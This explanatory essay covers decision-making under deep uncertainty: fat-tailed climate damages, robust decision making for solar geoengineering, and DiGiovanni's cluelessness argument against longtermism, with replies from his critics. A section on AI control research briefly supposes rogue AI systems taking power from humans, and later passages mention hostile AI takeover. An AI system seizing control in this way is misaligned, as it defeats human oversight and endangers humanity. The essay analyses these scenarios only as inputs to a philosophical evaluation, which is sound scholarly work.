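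Savage's postulates already exclude such a function because they require utility to be bounded. But they do not specify the bound, and Weitzman replies to objections like Nordhaus's that its size may then determine the result. Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) provides a simple model for testing this, in which warming of $T$ degrees reduces consumption to $1/(1+T)$ of its present level. Pindyck compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for $T$, both of which give warming above 4.5°C a probability of about 10%. The probability of warming above 20°C is 1.7% with the fat tail and 0.0045% with the thin one.

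With $\eta$ equal to 2, marginal utility is $(1+T)^2$. Multiplying this by the fat-tailed probability density gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(1+T)^{-1/3}$, which shrinks too slowly for expected marginal utility to be finite. Pindyck therefore assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some point. The table gives expected marginal utility in his model for several such points.

| Consumption below which marginal utility stops rising | Fat tail | Thin tail |
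|---|---|---|
| 12.5% of present level | 10 | 11.8 |
| 1% | 63 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 298 | 13 |
| No such point | Infinite | 13 |

The first row supports Pindyck, who argues that a thin tail can justify spending more on prevention than a fat one if marginal utility is bounded. But the next two rows support Weitzman. The fat-tailed result is no longer infinite, yet it rises almost fivefold when the floor on consumption drops from 1% of the present level to 0.1%. Setting $\lambda$ to 100 and to 1000 gives roughly these floors.

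One could reply that such losses are impossible. In Pindyck's model, consumption falls to 1% only if the planet warms by 99°C. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Warming also raises carbon dioxide levels, so the data should overstate the warming that carbon dioxide causes.

A limit on temperature does not by itself limit the damage, because nobody knows what extreme warming would do. Weitzman compares two formulas for the share of consumption that remains, $1/(1+\beta T^2)$ and $e^{-\beta T^2}$. If each is set so that 2.5°C of warming reduces consumption by 3%, they differ by less than one percentage point at 5°C. At 20°C the first leaves about 34% of consumption and the second about 14%, and no observations favour either formula at such temperatures.

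Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that the chance of a fall shrinks roughly as a power of its size. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if $\eta$ were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates. But the threshold may be lower. His exponent seems to describe the chance of consumption falling below a given level, in which case the threshold is 3 rather than 4. For falls of more than 70%, he estimates an exponent of only 2.36, though with wide uncertainty. These disasters also happened to single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

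Nordhaus is probably right that nobody has yet found a real case in which extreme outcomes make the calculation diverge, but such outcomes can matter a great deal even when it converges. Quiggin (2018) estimates in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely", with a probability of at most 5%. Nordhaus (2011) concludes in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis is appropriate.

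### Robust decision making

Some analysts respond to deep uncertainty by giving up the search for the option with the highest expected utility. In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, they look for an option that performs acceptably under a wide range of assumptions. They usually proceed as follows:

1. They list the options, the uncertain factors, the measures of success, and a model that connects them.
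2. They run the model for each option under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, without first deciding how probable each combination is.
3. They compare the options in each run. A common measure is *regret*, the difference between an option's result and the best result available in that run.
4. They search the runs in which a promising option does badly for a few conditions that most of these runs share and few of the others do. This is called *scenario discovery*.
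5. They revise the option to protect it under those conditions, and repeat the process.

A small example uses two uncertain factors and a new set of invented utilities. Regret is in brackets.

| | Injections continue, small rainfall shifts | Injections continue, large rainfall shifts | Injections halt, small rainfall shifts | Injections halt, large rainfall shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | −40 (30) | −40 (5) | −40 (0) | −40 (0) |
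| Full deployment | −10 (0) | −60 (25) | −90 (50) | −110 (70) |
| Limited deployment | −22 (12) | −35 (0) | −50 (10) | −60 (20) |

Suppose the analysts accept a regret of up to 15. Full deployment fails in three of the four cases, and no deployment fails in one. Limited deployment also fails in one, when injections halt and rainfall shifts are large. The analysts might then add an agreement to phase out injections gradually and test whether it lowers the regret in that case to 15 or less. None of this requires agreement on the probability of a sudden halt, although people may still need a view about it to choose between options that fail in different cases.

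Robust decision making is useful when analysts know the possibilities but not their probabilities, as with many of the gaps the Royal Society identifies. It does not solve the problem of unlisted possibilities, because analysts choose the uncertain factors in the first step. If they leave one out, none of the runs includes it, so scenario discovery cannot find it.

In 1930 the method would have made CFC look better. If the analysts had varied the probability of an ammonia leak from 0 to 20%, ammonia's expected utility would have ranged from 0 to −20, while CFC's would have stayed at −5. The greatest regret would have been 15 for ammonia and 5 for CFC, so CFC would have been the more robust choice.

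Analysts can add an "unexplained loss" to the list of uncertain factors and vary its size and probability. This is a good precaution, but it repeats the break-even calculation with the same two unknown numbers. The last step, revising an option to make it easier to stop or monitor, is more distinctive because it may also protect against harms that analysts haven't listed. This protection is limited for aerosols, since a sudden stop is itself dangerous and a slow harm might take decades to detect.

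### What an expected-value figure can report

An expected-value figure for solar geoengineering can summarise the effects that scientists have listed, given stated probabilities and a stated way of valuing the results. Advisers can add a break-even figure for unlisted effects. Using the numbers in the first table, an adviser could tell a minister that deployment is better by 10 on the listed effects, but that a 1% chance of an unlisted loss of 990 would cancel this advantage if not deploying carried no unlisted losses. The minister can then ask whether comparable interventions have led to surprises of that size, and whether continued warming might also lead to them.

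If the adviser instead gives a single overall figure, such as −10.1 or 9.8, the minister can't tell that the two figures differ only because of an assumption about the unlisted effects of warming. An overall figure also doesn't show who would gain and who would lose. A programme that was better on average could still worsen droughts in some regions, and scientists cannot yet say which.

The figure for the listed effects also does not reflect how thoroughly anyone has looked for others. It could be 10 after one year of research and still 10 after thirty years that turned up nothing new, but the minister would have much better reason to rely on it after thirty years.

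## Reducing catastrophic risk for the long-run future: the argument from unawareness

Longtermists regard improving the long-run future as a moral priority. Many recommend reducing the risk of human extinction, because the future may contain so many people that even a slight reduction seems to have enormous expected value. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this recommendation is unsupported because of effects we haven't listed. He thinks the same of any recommendation based on an act's total consequences, including one to do nothing.

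### Three premises

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as a claim about impartial preferences. A preference is impartial in this sense if it rests on comparing the possible consequences of two acts for everyone they might affect, however distant in space or time. He argues from three premises:

1. An impartial preference for one act over another is justified only if we in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the first act a higher expected value.
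2. If our understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting our idealised self to rank the first act above the second, below it or level with it.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

It follows that no impartial preference is justified.

The first premise does not require anyone to calculate an expected value. The idealised self has the same evidence as the actual person but can reason with a complete and detailed list of possibilities. In the refrigerant example, the engineer's idealised self would have listed ozone loss among the possible effects of CFC. To justify choosing CFC on impartial grounds in 1930, the engineer would have needed some reason to think that her idealised self would choose it too.

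The third premise relies on both gaps that Dietrich distinguishes. Lists of long-run outcomes are too coarse, since "AI systems with unintended aims take over" covers futures of very different value. They are also not exhaustive, because nobody has thought of every way the future could go.

People cope with unawareness well enough in everyday life. They understand how their acts produce results and have often succeeded in similar situations, so they don't need to list every possible effect of eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni thinks neither advantage carries over to the long-run future. Nobody has experience of AI systems far more capable than humans or of a civilisation spread across space. People who try to improve the long-run future have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look harmful. For example, early efforts to publicise the dangers of advanced AI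 may have encouraged people to found companies that build it.

The considerations people have found so far may also be a biased sample. DiGiovanni suggests that people who like to act may notice more reasons to act, while cautious people may notice more risks. Personal interests and chance conversations also affect which possibilities come to mind.

### A set of expected values

In place of a single expected value, DiGiovanni uses a set of them, which he calls *unawareness-inclusive expected value* (UEV). The agent starts with her listed hypotheses about the future and adds a catch-all for everything else. She divides each hypothesis, including the catch-all, into more specific scenarios and gives each scenario $w$ a value $v(w)$. She cannot say exactly how likely the scenarios are, so she uses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability functions that are consistent with her evidence and principles.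 The UEV of an act $a$ is the set of expected values that these functions produce:

$$\mathrm{UEV}(a) = \Bigl\{ \sum_w p(w \mid a)\,v(w) \;:\; p \in \mathcal{P} \Bigr\}.$$

For example, after an AI takeover, machines might turn the reachable universe into paperclips, or they might leave humanity 1% of it. One probability function gives these scenarios weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another reverses the weights. If we give the scenarios invented values of 0 and 10, a takeover has an expected value of 2 under the first function and 8 under the second.

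One act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set. If the two acts have the same expected value under every function, they are equally good. Otherwise they are incomparable, and their total consequences give no reason to choose either.

This can make a clearly beneficial act incomparable with a gamble. Suppose one act is worth 1 under both of two probability functions, another is worth 10 under one and −10 under the other, and doing nothing is worth 0 under both. The first act is better than doing nothing, but the second is incomparable with both the first act and doing nothing.

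### Representation theorems without completeness

Sets of probabilities also arise in representation theorems that drop the completeness axiom. To see why, suppose the utilities are fixed, so that each act can be described by its utility in each of $n$ states. If preferences satisfy an independence axiom like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, the ranking of $f$ and $g$ depends only on the differences $d_i = f_i - g_i$. A list of differences is favourable if the agent weakly prefers $f$ to $g$. By transitivity and independence, adding two favourable lists or multiplying one by a positive number gives another favourable list, so the favourable lists form a cone.

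If preferences are complete, either a list or its negative is favourable. Given continuity, and unless the agent is indifferent between everything, the cone then fills exactly half of the space. Its flat boundary has an equation of the form $p_1 d_1 + \dots + p_n d_n = 0$. Scaled to add up to one, these weights are the agent's probabilities. (They cannot be negative if she always likes having more utility in a state.)

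Without completeness, the cone can be narrower. It is then the overlap of several half-spaces, each with its own weights, so

$$f \succeq g \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i p_i f_i \geq \sum_i p_i g_i \;\text{ for every } p \in \mathcal{P}.$$

The economist Truman Bewley proved a well-known theorem of this kind in 1986. If the agent cannot rank all the outcomes either, she may need a set of utility functions as well, as in Blume and colleagues' theorem.

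An engineer in 1975 who put the probability of ozone loss between 0.1% and 2% could not have ranked CFC and ammonia as refrigerants, because CFC was better if the probability was 0.1% and ammonia was better if it was 2%. If new evidence had raised the lower limit to 1%, ammonia would have been better at every probability in the range.

The theorem shows that an agent can leave some acts unranked and still obey the other axioms, but it doesn't determine how wide her set of probabilities should be. It therefore doesn't support DiGiovanni's third premise, which concerns how little people know. His first premise doesn't need a theorem, because it is a moral claim about what justifies a preference. The formal background is relevant only to the second premise, and even there DiGiovanni says that his argument doesn't depend on a particular model of imprecise probability.

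DiGiovanni's critics cannot refute him by citing Savage's theorem, because it assumes that preferences are complete. Even if a donor had a complete ranking of the options, the theorem would only describe that ranking, and DiGiovanni is asking what justifies it.

*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* raises a different formal objection. The essay argues that utilities get their meaning from how they combine with probabilities to guide action, and that DiGiovanni's degrees of belief are not the ones a theorem derives from preferences. He can reply that $v$ measures total welfare rather than strength of preference. But utility need not be proportional to a good such as welfare, so he then needs a separate argument for weighting welfare by probability and adding up the results.

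### Effects that two acts share

Suppose act A is better than act B by 5 on their listed effects, and unlisted effects add between −20 and +15 to this difference. The total difference then runs from −15 to +20, so neither act is better. Improving A by 1 moves the range to between −14 and +21, which still gives no ranking. If the acts had been equally good, this improvement would have made A better.

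The range narrows if the acts share many of their unlisted effects, because an effect that occurs to the same extent whichever act we choose adds nothing to the difference between them. In the table, we assume that the range shrinks in proportion to the share of unlisted effects the acts have in common.

| Share of unlisted effects in common | Unlisted effects add | Total difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
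| None | −20 to +15 | −15 to +20 | No ranking |
| Half | −10 to +7.5 | −5 to +12.5 | No ranking |
| Four-fifths | −4 to +3 | +1 to +8 | A is better |

A is better once the acts share more than three-quarters of their unlisted effects. DiGiovanni's rule accounts for shared effects because it compares the acts under one probability function at a time. If we instead calculated a separate range for each act and checked whether the ranges overlapped, an act with a wide range would be incomparable with itself.

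This suggests looking for justified preferences among very similar acts, such as two ways of running the same research programme. DiGiovanni can reply that even small differences between acts may change which people are born or which ideas spread, and so lead to very different futures. His third premise requires such differences to outweigh the listed advantage for every pair of acts, which is much harder to defend than the same claim about a typical pair.

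### AI control

DiGiovanni applies UEV to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from taking power from humans. He considers four long-run futures, in which the values that permanently govern civilisation are those of rogue AI systems, benevolent humans, malevolent humans, or none of these. The value of the research is the sum of the changes it makes to each future's probability, each multiplied by that future's value.

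In one of his calculations, the research lowers the probability of a future under rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability of a benevolent human future by 1 point, a malevolent one by 0.1 and the catch-all by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the research is worth

$$-0.02 \times 0.7 + 0.01 \times 2 - 0.001 \times 0.2 + 0.009 \times 0 = 0.0058.$$

If a benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni allows for such a low figure because humans might be less cooperative than AI systems or reflect less on their values. The table gives this comparison and two others, each under different assumptions.

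| Estimate that varies | Higher result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|
| A benevolent human future is worth 2 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers or raises the probability of a rogue AI future by 0.5 points, and the catch-all makes up the difference | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The research raises the probability of a benevolent human future by 0.2 or 0.04 points, and the catch-all makes up the difference | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

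The first row concerns *outcome robustness*, DiGiovanni's term for whether the intended change would be good. The other rows concern *implementation robustness*, or whether the work would bring about that change without doing more harm elsewhere. For example, control research might make AI companies complacent, or affect international rivalry in a way that leads to war.

DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers to illustrate that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. If his ranges are reasonable, the research could be good or bad, but the example doesn't show that they are reasonable. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have denied that any plausible imprecision undermines the case for longtermism. They think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which reducing AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per \$100 in expectation.

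DiGiovanni's ranges may also be too wide because he treats the values of the different futures as independent. Whatever makes a human future worth only 0.2 might also make a future under rogue AI less valuable. A set that reflected this connection could exclude the combination of 0.7 and 0.2, which makes the research look worst. He describes the independence assumption as a simplification and invites others to find a more detailed model in which the acts can be ranked.

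### Cluelessness and cancellation

Philosophers had discussed similar problems under the name *cluelessness*. In 2016 Greaves distinguished simple from complex cases. In a simple case, we have no more reason to expect an act's unforeseeable effects to be good than bad. Helping a stranger across the road, for instance, might change who is born centuries later, but we have no reason to think the change would be for the worse. In a complex case, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would be systematically better than another's and other reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

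Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020) uses a set of probability functions and counts one act as better than another only if it is better under every function in the set. On this view, it may be indeterminate whether giving to an anti-malaria charity is better than giving elsewhere. DiGiovanni uses the same rule but focuses mainly on imprecision that comes from possibilities the agent's list omits or describes too coarsely. The engineer of 1975 who could not estimate the probability of ozone loss was instead clueless about a possibility on her list.

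The simple case suggests that unknown good and bad effects cancel. MacAskill takes this view of an act's effects on who will be born in the distant future. If the same is true of all unlisted effects, an altruist can rank acts by their listed effects alone.

DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new effect can upset this balance. Suppose somebody campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may be conscious. She thinks the unlisted effects of campaigning are equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, so they average zero. Then she realises that public sympathy for AI systems might help hostile ones take over. She adds this harm to her list, but it is also evidence about the effects she still hasn't listed.

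| How likely she was to discover such a harm | Average value of the remaining unlisted effects |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely if the remaining effects are bad | −3.3 |
| Equally likely either way | 0 |
| Twice as likely if the remaining effects are good | +3.3 |

The first row makes sense if one harm is a sign of others. The last row makes sense if people tend to notice the worst harms first, so that a discovery suggests they have already found most of the worst ones. She has little evidence about which row is right. Robi Rahman, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that if the discovery breaks the balance, she should update in the direction it indicates. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and that the overall update is ambiguous.

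This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that unlisted effects always average to zero. It does not refute someone who gives each of the three rows a weight and arrives at a single number, because she is relying on her best guess about the weights, not assuming that unknown effects cancel.

### The case for best guesses

Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman argue that people make better decisions when they use precise probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because comparing how well methods do on average requires a set of decisions and a weight for each, which is already a precise probability distribution. He can accept that precise forecasts do well in fields where people can check them, but he objects to treating those fields as representative of the long-run future.

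Lewis also argues that if our guesses are at least slightly better than chance, we can always use them to decide which act to prefer. DiGiovanni replies that success in near-term forecasting is only weak evidence that guesses about total consequences are better than chance. Even if they were, they wouldn't be a good enough guide when a wrong guess does more harm than a right one does good. Someone who is right 51% of the time, gains 10 when right and loses 20 when wrong loses 4.7 per guess on average.

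West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes a way to make guesses more trustworthy. On this account, people know the relevant facts but haven't had time to work out all the implications, and the resulting unawareness can be bounded and estimated. This fits an investor who has overlooked something she could have deduced, but it fits the engineer of 1930 less well, because she could not have deduced the facts she lacked about the stratosphere.

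Others defend precise guesses by attacking incomplete preferences. Suppose an altruist cannot rank B against either A or a version of A that is worse by \$1. She may swap A for B, and then B for the worse A. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something worse than she started with. She can avoid this by remembering that she once had A and refusing the second swap. The argument against her therefore assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. DiGiovanni finds this assumption far less plausible than his own first premise.

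The philosopher Caspar Hare described a different problem in 2010. A fair coin decides which of two boxes contains A and which contains B, and somebody then adds \$1 to the left box. The left box is better by \$1 under every probability function, so the altruist prefers it. But she is certain that she would lose this preference if she looked inside, because she has no preference between A plus \$1 and B, or between B plus \$1 and A. DiGiovanni replies that principles of deference to a better-informed self do not show which act has better expected consequences.

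This reply also answers the argument from swaps. Even if rationality requires a complete ranking, that does not tell an altruist whether to rank extinction prevention above or below doing nothing. But it does count against the rule that she should leave them unranked, and anyone who keeps that rule has to accept odd results such as Hare's.

### Is the standard for justification too high?

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, debated the argument during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that an accompanying competition drew 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, found the winning essays promising but had not significantly changed their minds.

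A common objection is that the first premise demands too much. A chess player who can see only two moves ahead may have a good reason to protect her king without any idea what a grandmaster would play. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* adds that it is unclear whether the idealised self has only our evidence or knows every consequence, and that even complete knowledge might not reveal a common scale for human happiness and the pain of fish.

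DiGiovanni accepts that it is unclear what it means to expect something of an idealised self. But he argues that a rule of thumb can justify an impartial preference only if there is reason to think it tracks total consequences. The chess player has such a reason, because people have played many games and seen that players with exposed kings tend to lose. Nobody has seen how attempts to prevent extinction affect the next million years. The chess example therefore shows that we can have good reasons without calculating, but not that we have them when feedback is impossible.

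Elliott Thornley's winning essay challenges the argument from within. Suppose that two probability functions value three acts as follows.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| A coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

DiGiovanni's rule does not rank C below A or B, although C is not the best act under either function. But the coin toss is better than C under both functions, so an altruist can justifiably prefer it to C. This contradicts the conclusion that no impartial preference is justified.

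Aldred and Tremlett publish a response by Jesse Clifton, another of the judges. He calls the argument neat but doubts that people can identify acts like C in practice, or that altruists who use sets of probabilities must prefer randomising. He also thinks that being best under some probability function is weak support for an act. For example, continuing to work at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function and terrible under another that recommends campaigning for a pause.

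Magnus Vinding objects to requiring every probability function to rank the acts the same way, because a single exception removes the ranking. He proposes degrees of justification instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the earlier example, if the acts share no unlisted effects, the score is 2.5/17.5, or about 0.14. A score above 1 means that the ranges do not overlap.

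This captures the idea that A has slightly more in its favour than B. But the formula uses a separate range for each act, so effects the acts share still lower the score. Clifton would prefer to start from the range of differences between the acts. His main worry is that the boundaries of the set of probabilities are so vague that we couldn't calculate a degree either.

### Where adequate understanding ends

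People make even ordinary decisions with incomplete models, and nobody concludes that they are clueless when they do. Richard Ngo therefore asks why they should be clueless about the impartial good. DiGiovanni answers that understanding becomes inadequate when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details.

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, tests this answer with a series of cases that become steadily less clear:

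- refusing to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction;
- stopping a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone;
- stopping an American president from launching a nuclear attack on Russia;
- trying to persuade the American government to take nuclear extinction risks more seriously.

If extinction would be bad, the first case is easy to judge. In the second, humanity might survive the attack and be better prepared for the next one, but this seems too unlikely to matter. A similar possibility matters more in the third, because some people would probably survive a nuclear war and might build a more careful civilisation. In the last, the campaign might also distract from greater risks or make the government more ready to retaliate.

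Buhler rejects the most radical reading of the argument, which is that nobody could ever have a justified impartial preference. DiGiovanni does not accept that reading either. He has said that people are probably clueless about every comparison at present, but might be able to make some comparisons with much more evidence and better models.

The lack of a sharp boundary creates a problem for the third premise, which places every real choice on the same side of that boundary. An example about AI control cannot establish this for choices whose harmful effects are much less likely or much smaller. The lack of a sharp boundary is not a strong objection by itself, since some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest.

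### Starting from particular reasons

An altruist could also deny that her reasons must come from total welfare. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* considers a gift of £1,000 to an anti-malaria charity. There is good evidence that the gift may save a child's life, and this is a strong reason to give even if nobody can weigh it against every later effect. The general strategy of setting aside effects one is clueless about is called *bracketing*.

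The difficulty is deciding which effects to group together. If we group the saved children separately from all animals, we may be clueless about the animals and conclude that giving is good. But one commenter points out that we could instead separate the animals those children will eat from everything else. If we are clueless about everything else, including the children, we should then conclude that giving is bad. According to the essay, the grouping isn't arbitrary, because reasons depend on evidence. But there is also strong evidence that children who survive will eat animals.

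A second-placed essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, proposes grouping effects by person. On this view, an act is better if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone, leaving out people for whom we can't tell. Mogensen comments that the result may depend on how we pick people out. If we invent a name for whoever would be well off under act B, choosing A may be certain to make the person with that name worse off. DiGiovanni found the essay's defence partly persuasive, but he doubts that the approach would guide action, because an anti-malaria donation is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

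These proposals matter in practice because they tend to favour helping people alive today over trying to prevent extinction. Someone who instead defends precise best guesses may still prioritise preventing extinction, but her estimate has to include every speculative effect she can think of.

If none of the replies works, an altruist might ignore unawareness. In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) calls this a natural response because, if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one act over another, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that we would lose the guidance that other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, could have given us.

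But relying on those other reasons may not let us avoid considering consequences. In *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition*, one judge points out that on any plausible morality, we should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the number of children matters but the unknown effects of their later lives do not.
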